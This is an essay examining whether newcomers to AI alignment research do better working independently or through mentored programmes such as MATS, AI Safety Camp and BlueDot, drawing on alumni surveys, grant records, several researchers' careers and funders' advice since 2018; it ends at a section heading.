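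In the same survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research since starting MATS, but the most common kind was a LessWrong post (45%), which doesn't have to pass peer review. MATS asked whether the publications would have happened without the programme, and 78% of respondents answered "possibly not" or "probably not". People are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, and someone who enjoyed a programme may be inclined to give it credit.

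Alumni's opinions about what helped them are more informative. Of the MATS alumni surveyed, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the program or a significant part, and 82% rated their peers that highly. They found mentors with very little time or experience less useful. These results suggest that a good collaborator could provide much of what a solo researcher lacks, as *The leaky AI safety pipeline* claims. But fellows whom a mentor has already taught to do research may be more useful to each other than two beginners working together.

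Some respondents had tried working alone and disliked it. One described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said that the connections they formed at MATS had made a huge difference. Another had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. MATS selected these quotations, and it presumably had others from people who liked the freedom. One respondent planned to pursue about ten project ideas independently, starting with quick ones that would connect with other people's work. They wanted to avoid writing something that got a few votes on LessWrong and was then forgotten.

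### What the missing replies could hide

The alumni who didn't reply could change these results a lot. The 72 who replied were 46% of the total, so there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 didn't answer. About 21 of the 72 were working independently. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 13% (21 of 157), if none of the other 85 were working independently, to 68% (106 of 157), if all of them were.

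| Result | Among the 72 who replied | Lowest possible share of all 157 | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working or interning on alignment or control | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| Independent alignment research | 29% | 13% | 68% |
| Either of these | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| Published alignment research | 68% | 31% | 85% |

The extremes are very unlikely. If nonrespondents were between half and twice as likely to be independent as respondents, the true share would be between 21% and 45%. That range is still wide, and we would need to know more about the nonrespondents to narrow it.

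The direction of the bias is fairly clear for most of these results. People who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about alignment careers, so 78% is probably too high. The direction is less clear for the share doing independent research. People with demanding jobs may ignore the survey, which would inflate that share, but people who have struggled alone for a year may not want to report it, which would reduce it.

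MATS's data weakly suggest that late respondents differ from early ones. Only one of the 72 alumni in its statistics was working on AI capabilities. Two other alumni gave that answer, but they first completed the survey in September 2024, after MATS had gathered the data for those statistics. Of the three, two worked at Anthropic, at least partly on pretraining, and one was at an incubator for startups meant to help AI safety. Including the two late responses would triple the count, but MATS doesn't say how many people replied late in total, so we can't calculate a rate.

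### Independence after a fellowship

The independent researchers in the survey had already spent months with a mentor, worked alongside other fellows and, in most cases, published something. They are different from newcomers who work alone instead of doing a fellowship. Even if all of them were thriving, this would only show that a fellowship can prepare people for independent research, which would support joining a team first.

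The extension phase, which fellows can enter after the main programme, shows how some of them end up working alone. In spring 2024, MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants. Applicants needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, which usually came from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. Those accepted had less contact with their mentors during the four months, but most had a research manager and many had a desk in a shared office.

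About five months after the extension ended, 18 of the 36 answered questions about what they were doing:

- Six (33%) were doing independent research.
- Four (22%) were doing a PhD.
- Three (17%) were unemployed.
- One (6%) was upskilling in industry, outside AI safety.
- Either one or three worked at established safety organisations. MATS gives 6% in its summary and about 17% later in the same report.

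Only half of the cohort replied, so the true share of independents is between 17% and 67%. The publication figures are also uncertain. About 75% of the cohort published something, but MATS gives 57% both as the share of these people who had a paper accepted at a conference and as the share of the whole cohort with a peer-reviewed paper. If the first is correct, only 43% of the cohort had such a paper.

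Almost all respondents to a survey near the end of the extension gave joining an existing organisation as their first or second choice. MATS found no clear case of someone who aimed for a frontier company and got a job at one. Most of those considering independent research worried about its stability. Several of the six were therefore probably working alone because they had not found a job, even after a selective fellowship and an extension, so the figures are not evidence that independent research is attractive.

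The extension also shows what people lose with less structure. Some participants felt isolated, and several advised their successors to look for collaborators early and to plan for an absent mentor. In one case, new fellows set out to extend the research of a former fellow they didn't know, and an introduction at the start could have saved them several weeks. If this can happen inside MATS, it must be more common among people with no research manager to make introductions.

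### More recent figures from MATS

In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS claims that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded a startup in the field. It had 446 fellows by then, so these shares would be about 357 and 45 people. MATS doesn't explain how it arrived at the percentages.

The 80% figure is close to the 78% from 2024, which included independent researchers and fell to 49% without them. Applicants who want a job should therefore find out whether the newer figure counts people on personal grants. If it also comes from a survey that only 46% of alumni answered, the true share could be as low as 37%.

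MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It doesn't appear to have published the results itself, and they are available only in the unsigned analysis of its admissions described earlier. That analysis still contains debugging notes, but it does seem to be based on MATS data. According to the analysis, the survey should be treated as an upper bound on the programme's impact, because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to answer.

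The employment figures have a more basic problem. According to the accompanying text, 50–80% or more of the respondents in each cohort work at an AI safety organisation, but the table gives 83–100%. Across all 106 people in the table, about 95% work at a safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab, so at least 76% would have to work at both. Some safety teams are inside frontier labs, so the categories may overlap, but it is hard to believe they overlap this much. Respondents may have been able to tick employers they had worked with or hoped to join. Until MATS publishes the survey question, the figures are not worth using, and in any case the table has no category for independent research.

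The publication figures look more plausible. About 64% of the 106 had published something since MATS, close to the 68% in the 2024 survey. The share was much lower in the two most recent cohorts (33–40%), which had less time to publish.

The analysis also reports what alumni thought they had gained from MATS:

| Benefit | People who named it |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
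| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills come first in the table, but the conclusion in the text is that connections and credentials mattered more. That makes sense only if we add together the mentions of the CV, connections and references, which total 75 compared with 32 for skills. Some people probably named two or three of these, though, so the comparison is unfair. Skills also came first in the 2024 survey, which MATS published. When asked how MATS had helped with job applications, 49% of respondents mentioned skills and 38% mentioned a record that employers could recognise.

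Connections and credentials still matter a lot to the choice between solo and team work. A solo researcher can learn to code and run experiments from courses and replications, but will find it much harder to get a reference from someone who has watched them work for three months. This may explain part of any difference between the later careers of solo and team researchers.

### AI Safety Camp and BlueDot

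AI Safety Camp forms small teams that work part-time on a project for a few weeks or months. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin. Both of Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp, but Holton investigated independently.

Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 participants from three online camps instead of relying only on a survey. They found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp but had since published something unrelated to their camp project. Eight of these (8% of the 101) had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field and had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

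The assessment also included a survey, in which 4 of the 24 respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If none of the other 225 participants would have said so, the share falls to 4 of 249, or 1.6%. The online search was more useful than the survey, which fewer than one in ten participants answered. The assessment's final estimate is 5–10%. It doesn't compare participants with people who never attended, some of whom also started publishing in those years.

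Arb Research also used the LTFF's public database to estimate that the fund spent about $53,000 to support one person for a year of upskilling and about $80,000 for a year of research. The camp spent roughly $12,000–30,000 for each new researcher it produced. On these figures, upskilling grants would cost more per researcher even if every recipient stayed in the field. But the comparison favours the camp, because its alumni often needed a grant or another programme afterwards. One described leaving a job for the camp, completing MATS and its extension, and then doing about a year of independent research on a grant. If this person succeeds, both programmes and the funder could claim credit.

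BlueDot looked up everyone who took its beginners' course in 2022. *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 18 of the 342 participants (5%) were working on AI safety when they started, and that 123 (36%) were working on it more or less full-time by early 2024. BlueDot combined online profiles with a survey, so it avoided most of the problem of missing replies, though it may have missed people who say little about themselves online. Many of the 105 newcomers would probably have entered the field anyway, since they had already chosen to take a course on it. BlueDot didn't count how many were working alone.

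SPAR, the programme most newcomers can realistically get into, doesn't appear to publish comparable data on its alumni. However, a collection of 647 profiles from nine fellowships includes 13 people who took part in both SPAR and MATS, as many as for any other pair of programmes. Across the collection, 11% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards. Some were presumably still building their skills, while others may not have found a job.

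### What happens to rejected applicants

Chris Clay, who assembled the 647 profiles, asked for help estimating how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* reports that nobody seems to have done so. A programme could start by finding out what its rejected applicants did next. They are also the people most likely to have tried working alone.

Ryan Kidd, who heads MATS, believes that many of its applicants are very capable researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. He thinks independent research is a worse option for them than MATS. Without a programme, he says, they would apply for funding, move to a city with many researchers and hope that a mentor answers their emails. He knows many applicants, but he has an interest in the answer and offers no figures on how they fared.

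The admissions data suggest that some rejected applicants were as good as those who got in. In three cohorts, scores on a timed coding test predicted admission to MATS, with a randomly chosen admitted applicant outscoring a randomly chosen rejected one 70–78% of the time. But among those admitted, the scores had almost no relation to how mentors later rated their work. Everything in the application together explained only 8–34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort.

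These correlations probably understate how informative applications are, because mentors never rated the weakest applicants. But they still mean that a narrow rejection is weak evidence of how good a researcher someone would be. People who apply again do better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them pass the early stages. Someone who works alone for a year after a rejection and then reapplies may therefore have a better chance. The data can't show whether the year helped or whether the most promising people were the most likely to try again.

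A programme could collect better data without changing whom it admits. Kidd objects to admitting MATS fellows at random because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with, and because the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Neither is a reason against contacting people MATS has already rejected. Coefficient Giving has reportedly analysed MATS's impact in detail but hasn't published the results.

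Comparing people just above and below the cut-off would still leave out the fellows some organisers care about most. A reviewer of applications for ML4Good, which runs short courses in AI safety, expects the best three participants in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined. If that is right, a programme could do nothing for borderline applicants and still be very valuable. But the comparison is the right one for a borderline applicant deciding whether to spend another year trying to get in.

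ML4Good's published impact assessment gives the survey response rate and the full cost per outcome, but has no comparison group. ML4Good says it will try to follow up applicants rejected from its next cohort. If it also asks them whether they worked alone, for how long and who gave them feedback, it could produce the first figures on people who took up independent research because no programme accepted them.

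## Individual careers cited as successes and failures

Surveys and grant records show roughly how many people end up working alone, but not how they got there. Newcomers mostly learn about that from the careers of a few well-known researchers, including John Wentworth, Steven Byrnes, Neel Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn. All four have done well and worked outside an institution at some point, but they started from very different positions, and two of them were independent only briefly.

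People who were disappointed have published much less. Some left a single comment under someone else's post, and others replied anonymously to a survey.

### Wentworth's long run on one agenda

Wentworth never went to graduate school, although he says his undergraduate courses looked a lot like a PhD programme. He had written a fair amount on LessWrong and looked into some problems about agency before he quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018. He received his first grant about a year later. In 2021, at 29, he expected to make about $90,000 and was publishing most of his work on LessWrong and its sister site for alignment researchers.

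By then his funders trusted him unusually strongly. When he asked the LTFF for $35,000 in 2021 to test an idea, four of the six fund managers gave the application the highest possible score. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the case for the grant, liked the project but said he would have supported it even if he hadn't. He thought researchers who had already done good work should have a sort of tenure, so they could pursue ideas other people didn't find exciting. Beginners can't get money on these terms because they have no earlier work to point to.

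The idea was the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is roughly that very different minds will end up with many of the same concepts because of how the world is structured. In *The Plan* (2025), his latest yearly update, Wentworth illustrates this with a gas in a box. The molecules collide chaotically, so any uncertainty about their motion grows exponentially until detailed knowledge of it is useless for prediction, but the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to describe the gas in those terms. If something similar is true of the things people care about, researchers could look for the matching concepts inside an AI system and direct the system towards them.

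Wentworth's main result so far is a mathematical condition for this kind of summary, which he calls a natural latent. Many separate parts of a system must each contain the same information, as when any small region of the gas is enough to estimate the whole gas's energy. That information must also account for all the correlations between the parts. He spent most of 2023 and 2024 on this. In 2025 he mainly looked for the next step, which he described as wide open.

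Readers disagree about how much Wentworth has achieved. One commenter under *The Plan* quoted his estimate from the previous year that he and his collaborator David Lorell would need to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. The commenter didn't see much progress by that standard, but admitted to not having followed the details since mid-2024. Another called the work interesting but guessed that at least 10,000 existing contributions had done as much for our understanding of concepts. In contrast, *Synthesizing standalone world models*, a funding proposal on Manifund, describes Wentworth and Lorell's recent progress as very promising. The applicant isn't a neutral judge, since the proposed project faces one of the same problems.

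Wentworth has succeeded in that he has chosen his own questions for more than seven years and other researchers take the results seriously. We don't yet know whether the work will help anyone align an AI system, and someone who wants to copy his career should be comfortable not knowing for a long time.

Wentworth also no longer works alone. Besides Lorell, he works with a researcher who recently left MIRI, the alignment theory nonprofit, and joined him full-time on natural abstractions in January 2026 while waiting to hear about a grant. This researcher already had a strong background in computer science and software engineering, but reported spending much more of the year so far studying than thinking new thoughts. Though nominally independent, they are much closer to a junior with Wentworth as a mentor. According to Hobbhahn, Wentworth had already supervised many MATS fellows by late 2022,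 with great results.

### Byrnes's two years of evenings

Byrnes came to alignment from physics. The Org's employment profile, *Steven Byrnes*, lists a PhD from Berkeley, a postdoctoral fellowship in applied physics at Harvard and more than five years in a senior technical post at Draper, an engineering organisation. Foresight Institute's *Steven Byrnes* gives the same outline in less detail.

In March 2019 he took up alignment as a hobby, his fourth long and intense internet hobby by his own count. He had a full-time job and children. His first project was a talk that summarised the field for beginners, because he finds it easier to study something if he needs the knowledge for a purpose. He gave the talk to one audience and failed to give it to a second. Then he blogged about some original ideas, which turned out to be bad. He had different ideas and wrote about those in his free time for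 about a year before he applied to the LTFF.

The fund rejected him and explained what was missing. He had little time, so he started working on those points slowly. Meanwhile, people passed his application around, and a few months later another funder offered him a grant. He kept his job until the new income was in place. The dates in the profile fit this account, since his job at Draper ended in February 2021 and his independent work started in March.

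He was a full-time independent researcher for only about 17 months before becoming a research fellow at the Astera Institute in August 2022. He had gone independent because he didn't want to move from the Boston area, where Harvard and Draper are located and where he still lives. Once an organisation would employ him there, he had less reason to depend on short grants.

The two years before the grant probably did more than the grant to make him a researcher. At ten hours a week, his hobby would have taken about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work. He worked through his bad ideas in this period without losing income. Someone with a six-month grant who needs a year to get past their first ideas will run out of money halfway through.

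His job also gave him more time to get lucky with a funder. If each funder had, hypothetically, a 25% chance of accepting an applicant like him, applying to four independent funders instead of one would raise his chance of a grant from 25% to about 68%. The true gain would be smaller because funders tend to like the same people. Still, a person with a salary can wait for all four answers, while someone who has already quit may have to take another job after the first rejection.

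Byrnes still publishes often, with 19 LessWrong posts in the first eight months of 2026, nearly all about AI. They drew an average of about 28 comments each. Some of those will be his own replies, but he clearly gets far more criticism than a beginner, whose posts experienced researchers mostly ignore.

Like Wentworth, he has made a long bet. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he says he is still working on the same threat as in 2019. He thinks that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm centred on the cortex, that this algorithm is different from and more powerful than language models, and that someone will eventually reproduce it. If he is wrong, much of his work will matter less.

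In the same review he compares his 2024 neuroscience research to zipping down a street. He spent 2025 trying to apply what he had learned to the alignment problem, and *My AGI safety research* compares this to wading through waist-deep mud. He says he finds working things out in neuroscience much easier and more immediately satisfying. By 2025 he had six years of experience and a salary. A solo researcher who struggles like this in their first year may decide that they have no talent for research, when the problem is simply very hard.

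### Nanda and Hobbhahn: independent between institutions

Nanda has only an undergraduate degree, which makes him an appealing example for people who want to skip formal training. He joked in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that the most important thing he did was not waste five years on a PhD. But before working independently, he worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, and few doctoral students get a supervisor who knows their topic that well.

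In November 2022, Hobbhahn described Nanda as on a path similar to Wentworth's, with an agenda that no existing group was pursuing. Nanda soon left that path. He joined Google DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher, but the team's lead stepped down a few months later and Nanda took over without knowing whether he would be good at the role. By the time of the interview, he was 26 and had been in the field for about four years, including his time at Anthropic, as an independent researcher and at DeepMind.

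He told 80,000 Hours that his success was mostly luck, though he thinks people can improve their luck by getting to know others and agreeing to try things that can't go very wrong. Interpretability was exciting but tiny when he entered it. He says people in a small, fast-growing field can soon be among its most experienced for reasons that have little to do with how good they are. Hundreds of people now work on interpretability. A newcomer could look for another field that is about to grow, but nobody knows in advance which one will, and interviews like his leave out people who picked fields that stayed small.

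Nanda, who does not have a PhD, has since mentored about 50 people. At least seven of them do important work at frontier AI companies, and several more work in government or regulation. He mentors mainly through MATS, a supervised programme, and directs people to it when they email him to ask for supervision.

When Hobbhahn wrote his advice, he had been doing independent research alongside his PhD in machine learning for about a year and was about to take six months off to work on AI safety full-time. He already knew how to do research, and he could return to his PhD if the six months went badly. He called his own experience great but warned that some people excel at independent research while others get almost nothing out of it.

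He went on to head Apollo Research, which now employs other people to work on alignment. An unnamed respondent to MATS's alumni survey wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS", though alumni may be generous to a programme when answering its questionnaire. Founders of two other organisations, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval, said that theirs would probably or possibly not have existed otherwise. The respondent who wrote about Timaeus, which also grew out of a research agenda, was more cautious, saying that a similar agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but perhaps a year or more later.

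### Mixed and disappointing accounts

The fullest public account of a difficult transition comes from a software developer who moved into AI safety in 2022, after several years of senior experience. They had considered the move in 2018 but doubted they were suited to it. They gave themselves about six months to make the change and hoped to become a research engineer at an AI lab within the year.

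It took much longer. Open Philanthropy supported them and a machine learning bootcamp paid a stipend, but they had no stable income, and they had to move to another country that summer. They also think they spent too long on theory when their strengths were in engineering. Their English made this worse because they couldn't yet skim papers quickly enough to keep up with the literature.

In 2023 the researcher put 453 hours into a project that began at AI Safety Camp, working about nine or ten hours a week for most of a year. A NeurIPS workshop accepted the resulting paper, but they believe the team should have published what it had when the camp ended, because the extra months didn't improve the results. This was a team project inside a programme, so working with other people doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop a project in time.

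The UK government's AI safety institute accepted two of their proposals for a bounty programme, each of which took a few hours to write. They built one of the proposed tests in about three weeks and received a bounty for it. They consider this their best result, above their time at MATS and at ARENA, a training programme in alignment engineering, both of which took far longer.

Yet they would first tell their former self to find a structured programme and work hard to be one of the best people in it. This advice fits their own experience, since they may have needed the skills from MATS and ARENA to build a good test in three weeks. They would also start with projects of one or two months that senior researchers or the community had approved. Small projects suit independent researchers partly because a large lab can publish something similar within weeks and make a long project obsolete.

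The independent researcher who needed eight months for a first workshop paper fared better, but also came to favour more support. They had a collaborator on that paper, but say that trying to work alone had been hugely detrimental. They now want to help other newcomers find collaborators.

Nanda has a partial remedy for language models reinforcing flawed premises, as they did in this researcher's work. He tells the model that someone else wrote the draft and that he wants to hear what is wrong with it, so that a sycophantic answer would be a critical one. He warns that the model may then find too many flaws. The experiments with AI agents suggested that a beginner would still have to work out which flaws matter.

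Jozdien tried to be original straight away and lost heart, but he also got real feedback on what he had got wrong. He thought about the hard part of the problem only afterwards, and settled for a while on ontology translation, which means matching an AI system's concepts to human ones. He concluded that most people should start out intending to build skills. With that expectation, his early attempts might have felt like progress.

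Another researcher quit their job, studied for six months and then began experimental alignment research on their own. They had learned a lot and the work had opened up opportunities, but they said they had no strong evidence yet that the work was any good. They hold meetings with imaginary colleagues, including an engineer, a manager and an outsider with no loyalty to the project. They take minutes and sometimes use GPT-4 to play the parts. They find this fun and useful, but they still suspect that people are more productive in groups, and they don't think anyone should prefer to work alone.

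Two of the MATS alumni quoted in the previous section had a harder time. One found short grants stressful, was limited in which jobs they could take, and had begun to doubt that they would make a difference. The other found solo work lonely. Programmes can discourage people too. A third person told MATS that the fellowship had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community, and that they had become less involved since.

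### Training, mentors and money

The table puts the cases with enough detail side by side, with Jozdien's included for contrast.

| Case | Training beforehand | Time alone | Income | Feedback | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | Broad technical degree; data scientist | Self-employed since late 2018, with a collaborator in recent years | No grant for about a year, then grants | Forum readers, later Lorell | Still on his own agenda, and others have joined him |
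| Steven Byrnes | Physics PhD, postdoc, industry job | Two years part-time, then 17 months full-time | Salary, then a grant | Forum readers; the LTFF's reasons for rejecting him | Research fellow at Astera, still publishing in August 2026 |
| Neel Nanda | Undergraduate degree; job at Anthropic | A short period that included November 2022 | Salaried jobs before and after | Olah, before he went independent | Took over a team at Google DeepMind |
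| Marius Hobbhahn | Part of a PhD in machine learning | A year part-time, then a planned six months full-time | PhD position at first | University, contacts in the field and apparently MATS | Head of Apollo Research |
| Former software developer | Several years of senior experience | About two years, in and out of programmes | A grant and a stipend, but nothing stable | Programmes and teammates | A workshop paper and a bounty |
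| Author of the 2026 workshop paper | An earlier economics paper, which a journal rejected | Eight months, with a collaborator | Not stated | Collaborator, outside advisers, peer reviewers | Plans to help others find collaborators |
| Jozdien | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Some, on his early attempts | Put off further original work for a long time |

All four successful researchers had substantial technical training before they worked alone, though not all of it came from a university. Byrnes had finished a PhD, and Hobbhahn was in the middle of one. Wentworth had an unusually advanced undergraduate education and had worked for some years. Nanda had less schooling than the others, but his previous job was the most relevant to alignment research.

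These researchers differ more in how much mentoring they had. Nanda had an excellent mentor in his own subfield, and Hobbhahn had at least learned research at a university. Neither Wentworth nor Byrnes describes having a mentor in alignment when he began. They relied on public writing, and both wrote for a year or more before anyone paid them. Their careers seem to be the best evidence that a trained person can enter the field without a supervisor. They are weaker evidence that the two were better off without one, since Byrnes might have dropped his first bad ideas sooner if someone had read his drafts.

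Wentworth is also the only one of the four who clearly gave up a salary before he had a grant or a place to return to. He doesn't say how he paid for the first year, though a data scientist can usually save more than a recent graduate. Byrnes presents his own choice as the very low-risk option, but says it doesn't suit everyone because some jobs leave no energy for a side project.

All four had some useful experience when they started alone. Byrnes and Wentworth were new to alignment but had worked on difficult technical problems for years. Their careers support solo work for people with similar backgrounds, perhaps a physicist with a stable job or a data scientist with wide technical knowledge. Nanda's career supports it for someone who has already worked on a strong team. A recent graduate with no research experience doesn't resemble any of them, and would probably learn more from the case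 of the software developer, who had engineering experience and needed far longer than planned.

Funders have made similar distinctions. Gleave, an LTFF manager in 2021, said he set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because it is hard to be productive in isolation. He supported one applicant for a year partly because they had a PhD, received an hour a week of informal mentoring from Hubinger, and wanted to join an organisation, which the pandemic had made difficult. Byrnes was in a similar position, but without the mentoring.

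Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the fund that year, identified several risks of staying independent for a long time. Researchers can drift away from what the field needs, they get weak feedback on their projects and skills, and even their good work can attract less attention than it deserves because no organisation circulates it. He recommended sharing unfinished work more widely. Wentworth and Byrnes have done that for years, and it may explain part of their success, but many people who post unfinished work on forums get no response.

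### The people nobody cites

We know about these four because things went well for them. This survivorship bias affects both what we can learn from their shared traits and how likely success appears.

Suppose that 100 people with strong technical training and 100 people without it try independent research, and that ten of the first group and one of the second succeed. A newcomer who studies the 11 successful careers will notice that ten of them belong to people with strong training. If the newcomer is well trained too, they may feel confident, even though 90 of the 100 people like them failed.

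The 11 careers don't show that training helps. If 180 of the people who tried were well trained and 20 weren't, and everyone had a 5% chance of success, trained people would account for nine of the ten expected successes even though training made no difference. Wentworth aimed his advice at people who already had technical skills, so the people who tried may well have been mostly trained. Training very plausibly does help, but the reasons to think so come from how people learn research and from Sempere's grant review, where people who had done similar work before did better.

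Byrnes's career shows how easily someone can go unnoticed. If nobody had passed on his rejected application, he would probably have stayed at Draper longer and kept writing in the evenings. He might have found funding later, or he might have lost interest in this hobby as he had in three earlier ones. One of the MATS alumni is a postdoc in another field who thinks about alignment in their spare time, much as Byrnes did in 2020. Outsiders can't tell which people in that position will get a grant.

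Several readers of Wentworth's guide said they wanted to do what he had done. They included the commenter who proposed an eight-week trial, a reader who felt encouraged to apply to the LTFF, and an unhappy academic who was waiting until they had a better safety net. Their careers, unlike Wentworth's, are not public, and the later reviewer was still hoping to hear from someone the guide had started on this path. If two of these readers tried for a year and then went back to ordinary jobs, the guide would look as successful as it does now.

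The disappointing accounts have a milder version of the same problem. The software developer has a workshop paper and a bounty, the 2026 paper got through peer review, and Jozdien was still taking part in forum discussions when he described losing heart. All three people were still in the field when they wrote. Someone who left after a lonely year and no longer reads the forums has little reason to post about it, and may not want a future employer to find the post. So even the cases cited as failures probably went better than the typical failure.

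A newcomer can get a fairer picture by choosing a group of people first and then finding out what happened to each of them. The LTFF round that gave Wentworth $35,000 also funded several other individuals to work on alignment, and its list of grants is public. Looking them all up, including those the reader has never heard of, would take an afternoon. A participant in a course or local group could do the same with everyone who said two years ago that they planned to work independently, and ask those who stopped how long their money lasted and who read their work.

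## How the advice has changed since 2018

Grantmakers and mentors have watched far more newcomers try alignment research than the few dozen whose careers someone could look up in an afternoon, so their advice is a kind of expert testimony. But they see only part of what happened, and some have a stake in which path newcomers choose because they run a programme, hire juniors or give out grants.

Newcomers in 2026 mostly hear that they should find a mentor or a team, while in 2021 Wentworth was telling them how to work alone. But most of the people who now recommend supervision have said similar things for years, and the oldest advice was already to learn from others first, so the contrast doesn't show that the experts tried independence, saw it fail and changed their minds.

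### Critch's advice to juniors in 2018

*Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* (2018) is part of an email from Andrew Critch, posted with permission by a recipient. Critch founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers who study threats to humanity's survival, known as existential risks or "x-risks". He was fairly concerned that some people were telling anyone who really cared about AI safety to go into general AI research, which makes systems more capable. He made an exception for very junior researchers who were using general AI research to improve their skills until they could contribute to safety.

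In 2018, those junior researchers mainly had to choose between learning to do research in another area of AI and trying to work on safety immediately. MATS didn't exist yet, so Critch couldn't have recommended it to them.

One reader agreed that skills matter more than output at first, but disagreed that beginners should "consume" more than they "produce". The reader had met people who were extremely good at absorbing material as students but got completely lost when they had to find a new problem. People still make this objection to teams that give juniors tasks but no practice in choosing them.

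Forecasts that transformative AI would arrive soon, known as short timelines, were already part of the discussion in 2018. *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, a summary of Critch's opinions, says that its author used to expect such AI in 25 to 100 years but by 2018 found ten years plausible. If it did arrive in ten years, a five-year PhD begun in 2018 would have taken half the remaining time.

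### The fund managers disagree, 2020–21

The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) answered questions from the public from December 4 to 7. Its five volunteer managers had read many applications from people who wanted to work alone, and they could see what grantees produced. They knew much less about people who never applied.

A reader asked whether the fund was doing enough to keep independent researchers going, since few seemed to get a second grant. Adam Gleave, one of the managers, replied that the fund was happy to renew a grant if the person had made strong progress and independence was still their best option. The bar for renewal was higher because the fund took risks on first grants and wouldn't continue one that clearly wasn't working. Many grants to individuals were also for a career change or a single project, so he didn't expect most of them to be renewed.

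Gleave tended to think that people find it hard to do great work independently. Before funding someone long-term, he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit them. He said some other managers worried more about bad incentives in established organisations, especially universities, and were more willing to fund independent work.

A commenter objected that safety organisations had too few openings for everyone who wanted to help, so a rejection was weak evidence of whether someone could have done the job well. Asya Bergal, another manager, agreed and said this was one reason she was excited about funding independent work at the time. Gleave largely agreed, and had seen extremely talented people rejected from AI PhD programmes that he was sure would have taken them a few years earlier.

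At the time, Gleave welcomed "bridge" funding for people who didn't quite meet the hiring bar but probably would within a few years. Employers avoid risky hires because firing people hurts morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time. A grant lets these candidates build a portfolio first, with the funder taking the risk. But he hesitated to have a large fraction of the field working alone for long, because he saw huge advantages in an organisation's structure and mentorship. If organisations were growing too slowly, he preferred to help them grow faster.

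The commenter replied that people could manage without mentors in AI safety, because the founders of the existing safety organisations had none. This is a fair point about the first people in a field, but it is weaker evidence about a typical newcomer. We don't know how many others tried at the same time, and some of the founders may have had good mentors in other subjects.

Gleave said he could become more excited about long-term independence if independent researchers formed flourishing communities. Another answer in the session suggests what such a community might cost. Asked how they would spend $1 billion, one manager guessed that about $100 million could be spent over ten years on improving LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and paying researchers who work mainly there. Other researchers would evaluate their work to keep them accountable. That evaluation would have supplied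 some of the regular review that people on solo grants lack.

The disagreement resurfaced after the fund's May 2021 report mentioned Gleave's fairly high bar for long-term independent research. A reader commenting on a later call for applications described the managers as sceptical of funding independent researchers. One manager rejected that summary and said almost no other funder had supported as many, but also thought independent research was a big trap for certain people, who would waste their talent and might have some pretty bad experiences.

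The reader answered that graduate school can do the same and lasts five to ten times as long, so the fund should be five to ten times as hesitant about it. The manager was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research, and believed the fund paid for far fewer people to attend graduate school, though they hadn't counted. They disputed only the multiple of five to ten, because many people quit a PhD that doesn't suit them.

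To illustrate the manager's point with invented numbers, suppose a student for whom a five-year PhD is a mistake has a 40% chance of leaving at the end of each year. On average, they would spend 2.3 years on it (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + 0.6⁴), which is more than twice the length of a one-year grant but less than half the full five years.

The reader accepted this and proposed that the fund tell independent researchers they could stop at any time and return the unspent money. The manager thought the fund had already done so a few times. This is a good idea for any solo grant, since it removes one reason to continue a failed project.

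### The 2022 guide

Charlie Rogers-Smith wrote *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) for people who were considering technical work but mostly hadn't started. He guessed that mentorship should be the main consideration early in a conceptual research career. He thought working closely with a strong conceptual researcher was probably better than a PhD, unless the PhD came with an exceptional adviser, and that a good PhD was probably better than independent work.

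This puts independent work last, but Rogers-Smith wrote repeatedly that he didn't really know how people should pursue theoretical research. He also warned that conceptual research was especially short of mentors, so his first choice might be unavailable. He listed independent work on a grant among the reasonable short-term options.

His advice on empirical research was firmer. He told students to choose a supervisor with time for them and to work on a topic that interested the supervisor. He said that pursuing their own ideas at that stage was risky and usually meant less mentorship. He also told them not to worry about whether the project helped with alignment, which is close to what Critch had said four years earlier.

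Elsewhere in the guide, Rogers-Smith gives reasons to be less deferential. He says a lot of the best recent work came from people, some of them junior, who thought about the whole problem. He also says most researchers think most alignment research other than their own is useless or even harmful. If so, a newcomer's choice of mentor largely determined which research they would learn to dismiss.

Rogers-Smith recommended that people develop their own views over time and suggested a test for conceptual research, in which they spend about 50 hours studying one topic and another 50 trying to say something new about it. The test takes two and a half weeks of full-time work, much less than the 12 to 16 weeks of Wentworth's trial. It is mainly meant to show whether people enjoy the work and find it productive, so he told them not to worry much if they had little to say.

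The advisers' opinions are not fully independent, because some of their agreement on the value of mentors comes from having read and edited each other's work. Rogers-Smith says that Neel Nanda helped him start the guide and that he copied passages from Gleave, Nanda and several others. Gleave, Nanda and Richard Ngo all gave feedback on it, and 80,000 Hours later recommended it to its own readers.

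### Ngo on the shortage of mentors

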